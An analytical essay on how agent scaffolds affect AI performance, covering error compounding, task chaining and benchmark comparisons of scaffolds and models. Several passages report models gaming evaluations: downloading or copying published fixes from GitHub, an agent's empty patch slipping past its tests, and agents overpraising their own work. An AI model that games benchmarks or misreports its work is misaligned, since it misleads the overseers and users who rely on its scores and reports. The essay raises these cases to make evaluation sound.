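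Users often don't know how reliable an AI system is on their particular task. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, illustrates this with a bridge that alternates between safe 2-meter spans and dangerous 8-meter ones. The average span is 5 meters, but a person crossing spends 80% of the way on the long spans, so the average they experience is 6.8 meters. Someone who accepts an experienced average of no more than 6 meters will stay off. Doubling the number of supports lowers that average to 3.4 meters, so the same person starts using the bridge.

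A user who knows which tasks an agent does well can delegate those early, which spreads the gain over time. People also differ in how much risk they accept, so total use would probably rise more gradually than any one person's use.

### Errors that cluster and checks that miss them

The 50-step calculation assumes errors are independent, which is probably wrong. Suppose half the tasks suit the agent perfectly and the other half have an error rate of 10% per step. The average rate is still 5%, but the agent now completes just over 50% of all tasks without help. Repairing 80% of the errors raises this to 68%, a gain of 18 points instead of 53. The SWE-Bench Pro V2 results partly fit this picture, since differences between tasks accounted for about a third of the variation in success.

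Errors can also become harder to repair as later steps build on them. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines control lag as the number of steps between when a scaffold detects a problem and when a correction reaches the model. During the lag, the agent keeps working from faulty information. A scaffold that eventually finds 80% of errors may therefore repair far fewer.

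A check can miss the same kind of error every time. If a check that repairs 80% of errors missed the rest at random, running it twice would repair 96% and raise success on the 50-step task to 90.5%. But if it can never detect the errors it missed, a second run adds nothing, and success stays at 60.5%. For example, rerunning the agent's tests in the slugify log would not have revealed the empty patch, because the tests checked the code and not the submission.

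Checks can also introduce errors. If the scaffold repairs 80% of errors but spoils 1% of correct steps, the agent completes only 37% of the 50-step tasks. These mistaken repairs remove more than 40% of the gain.

### Working around the weak steps

People can also reorganize a task so that one error no longer ruins all of it. Kremer describes how one of Rembrandt's assistants prepared a canvas and another painted most of a figure. Rembrandt painted the face and hands only if the earlier work was acceptable, so he didn't waste time on a spoiled picture.

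The 50-step task could work the same way. Suppose a person reliably checks the result at the end, and the agent starts over after each failure. With a 5% error rate, the agent needs about 650 steps on average to get one success. If the person instead checks after every ten steps and the agent repeats only the failed part, it needs about 84. The scaffold that repairs 80% of errors then lowers this to 55, which is a useful saving but not a breakthrough for a company that already checks in stages. For a company that checks only at the end, the scaffold makes a much larger difference, reducing the average from 650 steps to 83.

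*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how a company should divide a series of steps between people and AI. A person can do a step by hand or give AI several consecutive steps and check only the last result. If the result is bad, the AI repeats the whole run. The expected human time is the time for one check divided by the probability that every step in the run succeeds. Like the 50-step calculation, this assumes that failures are independent.

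In one example, AI succeeds at the first of three steps 95% of the time, the second 30% and the third 90%. If each step goes to whoever can do it in less time, a person does the first two and AI does the third, for a total of 35.4 units of time. Giving all three to AI takes only 15.6. AI often fails at the middle step, but including it frees the person from the first step, which takes 25 units by hand. A step that AI does poorly therefore need not keep it from taking over the others, provided retries are quick enough.

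The order of the steps also matters. Demirer and colleagues compare two arrangements of the same four steps, two of which AI does fairly well. If those two alternate with the harder steps, the company's cheapest option is to use no AI, at a cost of 28 units. If the two are adjacent, AI can do both with a single check, and the cost falls to 24.2. In data on business processes and occupations, they found that people are more likely to use AI for a step if AI also does the neighboring ones. This supports their account of chains but doesn't show whether the gains come suddenly.

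Their theory does predict sudden changes in who does the work. In an example with an easy and a hard step, AI quality rises smoothly on a scale from 0 to 1. AI takes over the easy step when quality reaches 0.5 and does both steps from about 0.92. The value of further improvement jumps at these points, but the total cost doesn't, because the company switches when the old and new arrangements cost the same. By their formulas, once AI does both steps, the cost falls almost 30 times as fast as quality rises.

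A scaffold that moved AI quality past this point in a single release would cause a real drop in cost. In the same example, raising quality from 0.83 to 0.90 saves the company 3.5%, while an equal increase from 0.90 to 0.97 saves 45%.

In a related result, *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) finds that companies may have to automate several tasks together, even if the machines improve smoothly. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and can do them better, which changes the gain from automating those. The effect should be weaker where tasks depend less on one another. *AI Adoption and Systemwide Change* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb) notes that a company can reduce this dependence by dividing its work into independent modules.

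### Better models follow the same curve

The chain formula is not specific to scaffolds. Without a scaffold, a model that makes errors in only 1% of steps also completes 60.5% of the 50-step tasks. If a scaffold already repairs 80% of errors, halving the model's error rate from 5% to 2.5% raises success from 60.5% to 77.8%. Keeping the error rate at 5% and raising the repaired share from 80% to 90% has the same effect.

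Zhang and colleagues accept that a better model makes fewer errors, but they argue that the response to an error depends on the scaffold and does not improve with the model. The second claim seems too strong. A scaffold can run a test and report that it failed, but the model usually has to find the fault and write the fix, so a stronger model would probably fix more of the errors that the same scaffold detects.

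New models also arrive in single releases, so they can cause jumps too. The size of a jump depends on how much of the improvement comes at once. Suppose engineers reduce the remaining error rate from 5% to 1% over a year, by the same proportion each month. Success on the 50-step task then never rises by more than about 5 points in a month. A single release with the same total effect raises it by 53 points. Scaffold work that starts years late could improve performance gradually or all at once, and it would produce a jump only if the improvement came all at once.

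## How much a scaffold adds to a fixed model

A new scaffold that arrives all at once causes a large jump only if it adds a lot to the models people already have. Researchers can measure this by keeping the model fixed and changing the scaffold. Their results range from no detectable difference in success to a hundredfold saving in cost, and much of that range comes from each study's choice of baseline.

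### Scaffold gains in units of training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made an early attempt to put such gains on a common scale. They reviewed techniques that improve a model after its initial training, including scaffolds. Five extra points on a mathematics test and five on a programming test may be worth very different amounts, so they converted each improvement into a *compute-equivalent gain*:

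*compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C*

Here *C* is the compute used to train the model, and *C′* is the compute needed to train a model that does equally well without the technique. A gain of 5 means the technique improves performance as much as training with five times the compute would.

Davidson and colleagues' clearest estimate for a scaffold concerns LATS (Language Agent Tree Search), which has a model explore many possible solutions as branches of a tree, test its code along the way and reflect on failures. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS outperformed GPT-4 with a prompt that contained a few worked examples. They estimated that OpenAI had used ten times as much compute to train GPT-4 as GPT-3.5, so the gain from LATS was equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training compute. If training compute were growing fourfold a year, this would equal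 at least 1.7 years of growth.

But LATS also needed about 80 times as much compute per problem, and GPT-4 had no scaffold here, so it couldn't run the answer it wrote. On HotpotQA, a question-answering test, Davidson and colleagues compared LATS with ReAct, a simple scaffold that alternates reasoning and actions, and estimated a gain of about 400. They call this estimate very uncertain, and the trend behind it is based on only two data points.

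They gave no estimate for most other scaffolds, either because they lacked data or because the model could not do the task at all without a scaffold. A model that only writes text can't play Minecraft or operate laboratory equipment, however much compute went into training it, so no value of *C′* fits the formula.

### A hundredfold saving on one leaderboard

The hundredfold saving that Gundlach and colleagues report is based on data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which records the accuracy and cost of agents on tests of programming, web browsing, research and scientific reasoning. Their data cover 18 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek. HAL typically runs each model both in a scaffold built for the benchmark and in a generalist scaffold, where the model does everything by writing Python code, so they could compare the same model in both.

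Most of the specialist scaffolds raised accuracy, though some did so only by using far more tokens. On ScienceAgentBench, a scaffold that has the model debug its own code consistently made models more accurate and cheaper to run. On GAIA, a test for general assistants, the specialist scaffold helped some models and hurt others, and any two models had only a 58% chance of keeping the same order when the scaffold changed. Cost savings reached about a hundredfold only in the strongest cases, including some on CORE-Bench Hard.

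Gundlach and colleagues equate such a saving with two years of progress because they assume that prices fall tenfold a year. But *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by mostly the same researchers, found that prices fell five- to tenfold a year from all causes combined, and only about threefold from better algorithms alone. At the threefold rate, a hundredfold saving equals a little over four years of algorithmic progress.

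To compare the influence of scaffolds and models, the leaderboard study used a regression of this form:

*log odds of success = a × log(price) + benchmark effect + model or scaffold effect*

Price and benchmark alone explained about 52% of the variation in results. Adding an effect for each scaffold improved the fit more than adding an effect for each model.

This is weaker evidence for scaffolds than it seems. Better models usually cost more, so the price term probably captures part of their advantage. Most of the scaffolds also appear on only one benchmark, which makes it hard to separate a scaffold's effect from the benchmark's.

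The generalist scaffold was also a weak baseline, at least for programming. Zhang and colleagues cite HAL results on a small set of SWE-bench problems, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% with the scaffold SWE-agent and 34% with the generalist one. GPT-5 solved 46% with SWE-agent and 12% with the generalist scaffold. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that all their gains depend on this baseline. They also had too little data from different dates to tell whether scaffolds had improved over time.

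### Splitting the variance between models and scaffolds

Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks, the scaffold often matters more than the choice between models of similar strength. In one of their examples, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the problems on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, in the standard SEAL scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, a difference of 9.5 points. The six leading models, all in SEAL, scored within 4.9 points of each other. These figures come from a leaderboard run by the software vendor Morph.

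Because the two scaffolds differ in many ways, the researchers also ran their own experiment. They tested three models in three scaffolds, running each combination twice on 100 SWE-bench problems. The minimal scaffold kept the whole history in the prompt, did not retry failed tool calls and accepted empty patches. The improved scaffold shortened the history, retried failed calls and gave the model clearer error messages. The full scaffold also checked each step and could return to an earlier state when something went wrong. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

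| Model | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

For each model, they calculated the variance of its three scores (the average squared distance from their mean), which averaged 18.5 across the three models. The variance among the three models within each scaffold averaged 2.4. By this measure, scaffolds mattered 7.8 times as much as models.

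Some models gain more than others from the same scaffold, and both averages include this interaction between model and scaffold. If we separate it out, scaffolds account for 88% of the variance in the table, models for 3% and the interaction for 9%.

These numbers depend heavily on which models and scaffolds Zhang and colleagues chose. They picked the three models for being almost tied on a coding leaderboard, so the variance between models was bound to be small. If Kimi K2.6 had scored 20 points lower in every scaffold, the ratio would have been about 0.18 instead of 7.8, even though each scaffold would have added the same amount. The minimal scaffold was bare by design, and without it the ratio falls to about 3.3. The researchers don't claim that their ratio holds everywhere.

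The gains depend less on which models are chosen. Moving from the minimal to the full scaffold added 13 points for GLM-5.1 and 8.5 for each of the others. Moving from the improved to the full scaffold added 9, 5 and 1.5 points.

### Small differences between working products

Scaffolds already in use tend to produce much closer scores. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three open-source scaffolds, Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands, on 50 command-line tasks. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% of the tasks in Goose and 50% in each of the other two. MiniMax M2.5 solved 38% in Goose and 46% in each of the others. With so few tasks, even the 8-point gap is uncertain (95% interval 0 to 18 points).

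OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, with only slightly more turns, but the number for Goose is suspiciously low. With Qwen, it works out at fewer than 800 tokens per turn, including failed attempts. That seems too few for a scaffold that has to send the model its instructions and a growing history on every turn. Goose reports only a single total, which may leave out some of this text. Vats and Golev list differences in token accounting among the likely causes of the gap.

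Other studies found smaller differences in token use. In the scaffold test that Dan and colleagues ran on SWE-Bench Pro V2, GLM-5.3 needed 3.5 to 3.7 million tokens per solved task in all three scaffolds. Kimi K3's token use varied more, but only twofold. The gap between the best and worst success rates was 0.9 percentage points for GLM-5.3 and 1.7 for Kimi K3. It was larger for the third model, Inkling, which solved 84.1% of the tasks in Pi and 91.6% in OpenCode.

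In this test, scaffolds explained 0.3% of the variation between individual attempts and models explained 2.7%. These shares can't be compared directly with the variances that Zhang and colleagues calculated from average scores. A fairer comparison applies the same ratio to the nine average scores in each study. The ratio is 7.8 in Zhang and colleagues' experiment and about 0.22 on SWE-Bench Pro V2, where Inkling was clearly weaker than the other two models. Scores above 95% also left GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 little room to differ. On the 51 hardest tasks, Kimi K3 solved between 41 and 45 depending on the scaffold, and Inkling between 21 and 32.

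These results don't show how much scores would have changed if the researchers had rerun the same model with the same scaffold. Liu and Han (2026) measured this in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, using seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. On the 45 hardest problems in a screened version of SWE-bench, a typical rerun changed the outcome of 13% of the tasks. Switching the scaffold also changed 13%, and switching the model changed 26%.

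Across four of the models and a larger set of about 450 problems, Claude Code scored an average of 0.2 points higher than the tiny mini-SWE-agent, with a 90% interval from -0.9 to 1.2. The two scaffolds' costs differed by less than 10% for some models and by a factor of three to four for another.

Liu and Han also ran Claude Opus 5 in a release of Claude Code from a year earlier. On the 45 hardest tasks, its score was within one task of its score in the current release. Forty-five tasks are too few to rule out a modest gain, but a year of scaffold work clearly didn't produce a large one.

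### Why the results disagree

Zhang and colleagues' minimal scaffold and HAL's generalist scaffold were weak baselines, at least for programming. Mini-SWE-agent is a strong baseline, despite its simplicity. This difference in baselines explains much of the disagreement between the studies, but some of them found large gaps even between widely used scaffolds.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, tested five models with four general scaffolds on three benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line tasks with a limit of eight hours each, Claude Opus 5 solved 57% of the tasks with the OpenHands scaffold and 30% with Pi. That difference, 17 of 63 tasks, is probably too large to be luck.

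Task length may be part of the reason. For four of the five models, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds was larger on Terminal-Bench 4 than on the other two benchmarks, which have shorter time limits. This fits the 50-step calculation, in which repairing errors matters little on short tasks. But Terminal-Bench 4 was the smallest of the three sets, and Li and colleagues counted only one run per task, so chance would also widen the gaps there.

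Technical faults can also produce large gaps. Pi puts no time limit on commands by default, so a command that never finishes can leave the agent waiting until the deadline. This happened in 34 runs on two of the benchmarks. In one case, Kimi K3 made the same mistake with the image editor GIMP in both Pi and another scaffold, openJiuwen. In Pi, it waited until the 40-minute limit and failed. In openJiuwen, the command timed out after five minutes, and the model found the mistake and finished the task within 11 minutes.

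The fault makes Pi a poor scaffold for Claude Opus 5 on these tasks, but not for every model. GPT-6 Astra usually set its own time limits, and it scored higher in Pi (60%) than in OpenHands (49%).

Liu and Han found a similar fault. With the model Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two scaffolds on the larger set of problems. In 34 attempts, the model's response reached the length limit and OpenCode didn't prompt it to continue, and 33 of those attempts failed. With a higher limit, successes on the affected tasks rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, though the improvement could be due to chance.

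The connection between a scaffold and a benchmark can matter more than the scaffold's design. Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the test and 73.4% with a complete one. Fixing an incomplete connection helps anyone who has one, sometimes a lot, but adds nothing for people whose software already works.

Access to the web can distort comparisons in the other direction. In early runs by Liu and Han, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the actual fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts, so the researchers discarded those runs and cut the connection. Dan and colleagues describe a leading model that copied published solutions on 351 tasks of the original SWE-bench Pro. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of them. The other 114 tasks make up almost 16% of the benchmark.

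This casts some doubt on the 9.5-point gain for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Code includes web tools, and the original benchmark left the network open, so the model may have looked up some of the answers. The leaderboard scores alone don't show whether it did.

Limits on steps and spending also affect the size of a gain. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, agents in the minimal scaffold often found a plausible fix but used up their 50 steps before finishing. A higher limit would probably have narrowed the gap. The full scaffold processed about 25% fewer tokens than the minimal one, so extra tokens don't explain its lead. A more expensive scaffold doesn't always do better, either. Li and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra solved 60% of the Terminal-Bench 4 tasks in Pi, at $4.66 each, and 52% in DeepSeek's scaffold, at $19.94 each.

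Finally, a scaffold may suit a benchmark better than it suits real work. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some of their specialist scaffolds could be overfitted to benchmarks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) mentions an extreme case in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. One of the benchmark's official scaffolds gave the model worked examples that overlapped with the test questions, at least in the airline section. The same paper shows that small tests are unreliable. Changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score by up to 4 tasks out of 15, but luck alone could account for about 2.

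Good scores on one benchmark may also be a poor guide to scores on another. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how consistently different scaffolds rank the same models, where 1 means full agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard and 0.15 on Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing test, though the second estimate is very uncertain.

### What a new scaffold could still add

A scaffold's gain can be measured against no scaffold, a poor one or a good simple one. The following examples show how much the gain depends on that choice.

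| Baseline | Comparison | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No scaffold | GPT-3.5 in LATS and GPT-4 with a prompt alone (Davidson and colleagues) | More than 10 times the training compute |
| Poor scaffold | Full and minimal scaffolds, three models (Zhang and colleagues) | 8.5 to 13 points |
| Scaffold that suits the model badly | Claude Opus 5 in OpenHands and in Pi (Li and colleagues) | 27 points |
| Good simple scaffold | Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent, average of four models (Liu and Han) | 0.2 points |

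Only a comparison with a good simple scaffold gives an estimate of how much a new scaffold could still add. A programmer who uses mini-SWE-agent already has a loop in which the model can run its code, read the errors and try again. Most of the large gains measured against no scaffold are therefore gains that programmers already have.

In programming, the remaining gain from a better scaffold looks small. In *SWE-Serve* (2026), a test of engineering work on the software that runs AI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 finished faster in their developers' own products, Codex and Claude Code, than in mini-SWE-agent, but they cost more and scored lower on average. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) puts the advantage of developers' own scaffolds at 2 to 4 points for recent Claude and Gemini models. Better models added far more, raising the score in mini-SWE-agent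 from 52.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 76.8% with Claude Opus 4.5.

Some results suggest that better scaffolds can add more. Zhang and colleagues cite an automated search for better scaffolds that raised GPT-5.4's score from 69.7% to 77.0% on an earlier version of Terminal-Bench. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports gaps of up to 28 points between three scaffolds, including the simple ReAct, for the same model.

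All of these studies compare existing scaffolds, so they can't put an upper limit on what a new design might do. They also focus on programming, where engineers have worked on scaffolds for years and an agent can check much of its work by running tests. In a field where people still paste questions into a chat window, even a scaffold as simple as mini-SWE-agent would be new, and the large gains over no scaffold are still to come.

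## Whether stronger models gain more or less from scaffolds

When a scaffold arrives late, the size of the jump depends on how much it improves the models available at that time. Suppose a new scaffold would raise this year's models' scores on some test by 20 points. If next year's models can do most of the same work without it, they might gain only 5 points, so a year's delay would make the jump much smaller. If they would instead gain 35 points, the delay would make the jump larger.

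Stronger models could plausibly gain either more or less from scaffolds. Under the product formula for complements, *M × S*, a better model gains more from the same scaffold. But a better model also makes fewer mistakes for a scaffold to correct. The experiments show both patterns, partly because tests have a maximum score and partly because "scaffold" covers very different kinds of software.

### Starace's experiment

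Before running any tests, Starace registered a prediction that the strongest models would be the least sensitive to the choice of scaffold. The experiment compared the simple ReAct loop with two scaffolds that add a planning step. In Planner-Actor-Rater, one model plays three roles, listing the next steps, carrying them out, and then either accepting the answer or sending it back. In planner-then-executor, the model writes a full plan without access to tools, then carries it out from a fresh prompt.

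Each of five models attempted 53 easier questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2) from GAIA, a test for general assistants. Each model made three attempts per question in every scaffold, for a planned total of 6,255 runs. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each model's scores in its best and worst scaffolds. It excludes runs that failed because of a fault in the connection to Anthropic's models.

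| Model | Gap on Level 1 | Gap on Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

Haiku is the weakest of the three Claude models and Opus the strongest, so the prediction held within the Claude family on Level 1. It failed on Level 2, where Opus had the largest gap of any model, scoring 56% in ReAct and 84% in Planner-Actor-Rater. A statistical test on both levels together also went against the prediction. But GPT-5.5, which already scored 76% in ReAct on Level 2, gained at most 6 points, so strength alone doesn't determine how much a model gains.

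These gaps combine gains and losses relative to ReAct. Haiku's 25-point gap on Level 1 comes mostly from planner-then-executor, which cut its score from 46% with ReAct to 23%. Haiku's best scaffold there beat ReAct by only 2 points. On Level 2, the best scaffold beat ReAct by 19 points for Haiku, 22 for Sonnet and 28 for Opus, so the gain there does seem to be larger for stronger models.

But ReAct had a web browser, while the other two scaffolds had web search and a text editor, so some of Opus's 28 points may come from better tools. Comparing the two planning scaffolds avoids this problem. On Level 2, their scores differ by 1 point for Opus, 4 for Sonnet and 26 for Haiku, which is the order Starace predicted.

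The connection fault affected only the Claude models, mostly in the planning scaffolds, and spoiled 43 of Opus's 258 Level 2 runs in Planner-Actor-Rater. Counting those runs as wrong answers halves Opus's gap from 28 points to 14. Leaving them out assumes they would have gone as well as the rest, which is doubtful. The fault could arise when the software had removed earlier web addresses from a long prompt, and long runs are probably the harder ones. The true gap is likely between 14 and 28 points.

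Starace also turned off the models' reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem in text before answering. With reasoning on, a model would often plan on its own, so the two scaffolds that make it write a plan might well have added less.

### How a maximum score hides gains

In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had AI models write scaffolds for other, mostly weaker models. The tasks were questions about what the people in a story know, believe and want. Each model writing a scaffold could try it on 195 sample questions before the researchers ran it on a hidden set of 3,900.

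With the same five builders, scaffolds raised GPT-5.4-mini's average score from 0.488 to 0.750, a gain of 0.262. The stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 0.761 to 0.871, a gain of 0.110. Gemini's absolute gain was smaller, but it also had less room to improve. The scaffolds removed a similar share of each model's errors, 51% for GPT-5.4-mini and 46% for Gemini.

Results on the individual benchmarks fit this explanation. On BigToM, both models started near 50%, and the stronger one gained 42 points while the weaker one gained 39. On MuMA-ToM, Gemini already scored 98% without a scaffold and lost 2 points with one. Scaffolds lowered Gemini's score in 9 of the 20 combinations of builder and benchmark, and never lowered GPT-5.4-mini's.

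Models with more room above their starting score tend to gain more (a correlation of 0.75), a pattern Qian and colleagues call a headroom law. Part of the correlation is arithmetic, because a low starting score increases both the room and the measured gain.

Some of these scaffolds also left the model little to do. Claude Opus 4.7 built one in which ordinary code and fixed rules answered nearly every question, with 88% accuracy. A scaffold like that would score about the same with any model inside it, so its gain must shrink as models improve. Its success mostly reflects the builder's skill rather than the latent capability of the model it was meant to help.

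Longer tasks leave more room for a scaffold to raise the success rate. Suppose the scaffold in the earlier 50-step calculation repairs 80% of every model's errors. The table shows how many percentage points it adds to the success rates of four models, from weakest to strongest.

| Model's errors per step | Gain on 50-step tasks | Gain on 500-step tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36 | 0 |
| 5% | 53 | 1 |
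| 1% | 30 | 36 |
| 0.2% | 8 | 45 |

The scaffold raises the 50% time horizon about fivefold for all four models, so on that measure it helps them all equally. But a researcher who tested only 50-step tasks would conclude that the strongest model no longer needed the scaffold. On 500-step tasks, the same scaffold would seem to have become useful only recently.

This ceiling effect could explain why Opus gained almost nothing on GAIA's Level 1, where it already scored 83% in ReAct, but so much on Level 2. Starace considers both this and another explanation possible, that good scaffolding matters more for strong models on harder tasks. The data can't separate the two. The calculation also assumes the scaffold fixes the same share of every model's errors, but a strong model may already catch the obvious ones, leaving the scaffold with those that are hardest to detect.

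### Models that suit some scaffolds better than others

In another test, one of the strongest models had a large spread in scores between scaffolds. *PolyWorkBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran eight models in four scaffolds on 67 office tasks that often mix languages, such as turning Japanese receipts into an English spreadsheet. Claude Opus 4.8, then one of the newest models, scored 92.3 out of 100 in Claude Code and 69.8 in Codex, a spread of 22.5 points. Its predecessor, Opus 4.7, had a spread of 18.8 points, while GPT-5.5 had a spread of 4.3 and GLM-5.1 had 0.9.

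Each of these scores comes from the best of three runs through all the tasks. If we instead take the best of the three results on each task, Opus 4.8's spread falls to 14 points and GPT-5.5's rises to 10. Much of the contrast between the two models therefore comes from how consistent they are from run to run.

Opus 4.8 did best in Anthropic's scaffold, and both Opus models did worst in OpenAI's Codex. But GPT-5.5 scored higher in Hermes (83.7), which OpenAI did not make, than in Codex (80.8). A poor match between model and scaffold can lower scores a lot, and people can recover the loss by switching to another existing scaffold.

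Studies conflict on how often such mismatches change which model performs better. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a study of 66 configurations in which the ranking of models reversed between scaffolds, while Starace cites a study of more than 70 model configurations in which the ranking stayed stable.

Some improvements do carry over between models. *HarnessCompass* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to improve a scaffold automatically, then ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in it without further changes. Sonnet's success rate was 73.8%, compared with 70.0% in the original command-line scaffold. Here too, the model's reasoning mode was off.

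### How models absorb scaffolds

The best evidence that models have absorbed older scaffolds is that they now perform well with very little scaffolding. SWE-bench uses mini-SWE-agent, a very small scaffold, to compare models on equal terms. The "100 lines" in its description cover only the agent's core. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) puts the software at about 9,000 lines.

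In July 2025, the SWE-bench team announced that mini-SWE-agent had solved 65% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked problems. By September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had solved 97% in the same scaffold, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). On the 42 problems that would take a person one to four hours, success rose from 31% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 90% with Opus 5.

Scaffolds used to make a large difference on this benchmark. Starace cites work by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, solved 33% of the problems with light effort to elicit its abilities and 62.2% with heavy effort. In newer tests by Vals AI, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 88.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 85.8% in Claude Code, while GPT-5.5 solved 82.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 76.4% in Codex. All four of these newer scores left room for a better scaffold to raise them.

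Those comparisons aren't perfectly fair to the products. Claude Code and Codex took about a quarter of the time and cost less than half as much, so they may have run with settings that limited the models' reasoning. The benchmark has also been public since 2024, so models may have been trained on some of the fixes. A model that had memorized fixes would look like it no longer needed a scaffold.

Anthropic reports removing parts of a scaffold as it moved to newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as its context window filled, so engineers had the scaffold clear the window and start a fresh agent with written notes. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly did not do this, so they dropped the resets. With Opus 4.6, they also dropped the rule that the agent build one feature at a time.

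Other parts of the scaffold stayed, including a separate planning step, without which the model built less ambitious applications. A separate evaluator, which clicked through the finished application to look for faults, became unnecessary for jobs that Opus 4.6 did reliably by itself but still helped with harder ones. These are one engineer's judgments on a small number of projects. The first attempt to simplify the scaffold removed many parts at once and made the results worse. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* concludes more generally that scaffolds contain assumptions about what a model can't do, which can become outdated as models improve.

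Models acquire many of these abilities through reinforcement learning. Developers have a model attempt long tasks with real tools and reinforce the behavior that leads to success. If a scaffold once had to remind the model to run the tests after an edit, training can teach the model to do so without the reminder. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* calls this process internalization and applies the term to planning, tool use, checking and recovery from errors.

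*Harness-S* (2026) demonstrates this with a small model, Qwen3.5-4B. When the model failed in its basic scaffold, the researchers tried variants of the scaffold that could help it succeed in different ways, then trained it on what worked. The gains remained when the model returned to the basic scaffold. They also carried over to Claude Code and OpenClaw, although the model scored lower in both than in the scaffold it had trained with.

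That last result points to a drawback of training a model inside its maker's own scaffold. According to the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), a model trained in only one scaffold often learns to solve tasks under that scaffold's conventions rather than in general. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) raises the same concern and proposes training in many small scaffolds. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that training in a variety of scaffolds improves results in ones the model has never seen.

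KAT-Coder's developers included mini-SWE-agent among their training scaffolds. If other companies do the same, mini-SWE-agent's strong results are partly due to models having been trained with it, and it is a less neutral test than it seems. A new scaffold, by contrast, might not show its full value until developers had trained a model to use it. Much of the gain would then arrive with the next model.

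### A disagreement from 2023

In 2023, the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Oliver Habryka disagreed about where agents' abilities would come from. Christiano expected people to build agents from models that each solved a step humans could understand. He also worried that neglecting agents could lead to a sudden advance later. Habryka expected developers to train models end to end, rewarding them for completing whole tasks in complicated environments, so more of the planning would happen inside the model. He noted that Auto-GPT, a program that had a model divide a goal into smaller tasks, did not really work.

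Christiano replied that written reasoning, simple decomposition and tool use already mattered. He was willing to bet that the gaps between a model's performance when it answers immediately, when it reasons in writing and when it uses tools would widen. He guessed that end-to-end training would make at most a marginal difference, and he had no strong view on more complex decomposition.

Another participant offered Voyager, a scaffold that enabled a model to play Minecraft, as a case where elaborate scaffolding helped. Habryka agreed it was a good example, but he suspected that a company like OpenAI would solve the problem mostly with reinforcement learning, plus a much simpler scaffold that mattered less.

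Habryka has turned out to be mostly right about training and hand-built decomposition. Developers now train models on long tasks with reinforcement learning, and a loop with one tool fixes bugs about as well as elaborate products do. The rise from 65% to 97% in mini-SWE-agent doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, since models changed in other ways too, but a rise that large seems unlikely if the effect were marginal.

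Christiano was right about tools. Even the strongest coding models run a long series of commands in a command line designed for people, reading the results as they go. Habryka hadn't disputed this; he had no strong opinion on tool use and expected models to use software interfaces much as people do.

Agents still split tasks into parts, but the model now does more of the splitting. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* reports that a scaffold that let Claude Opus 4.6 decide when to start sub-agents improved results on BrowseComp, a test of web research, by 2.8% over the best single-agent runs.

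### What training can't replace

Instructions that do some of the model's reasoning for it, such as a rule to build one feature at a time, are the easiest part of a scaffold for newer models to absorb. They may also add little in the first place. Barbaste and colleagues cite an experiment in which Lin and colleagues automatically improved a command-line scaffold, then tested which changes had helped. The improvement came from tools, long-term memory and middleware (code that runs between the model and its tools), not from the standing instructions alone. A scaffold made mostly of instructions loses value if it arrives late, because newer models may no longer need it.

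When a scaffold gives a model access to data or tools, however, the gain grows as models improve. On a task that requires reading a company's records or running a program, every model scores zero without the scaffold, so the gain equals the model's whole score with it.

Memory is similar. A larger context window lets an agent work longer before it runs out of space, but the model's weights don't change between sessions. If the agent needs information from last month, something outside the model has to store and supply it. After Anthropic's engineers dropped the context resets, their software still shortened the history automatically.

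Training can move only part of the work of checking from the scaffold into the model. A model can learn to run tests more often, but it still needs access to a computer to run them. Work that has no simple test is harder to judge. Anthropic found that agents tended to praise their own mediocre work, and that making a separate evaluator more skeptical was much easier than making an agent critical of itself.

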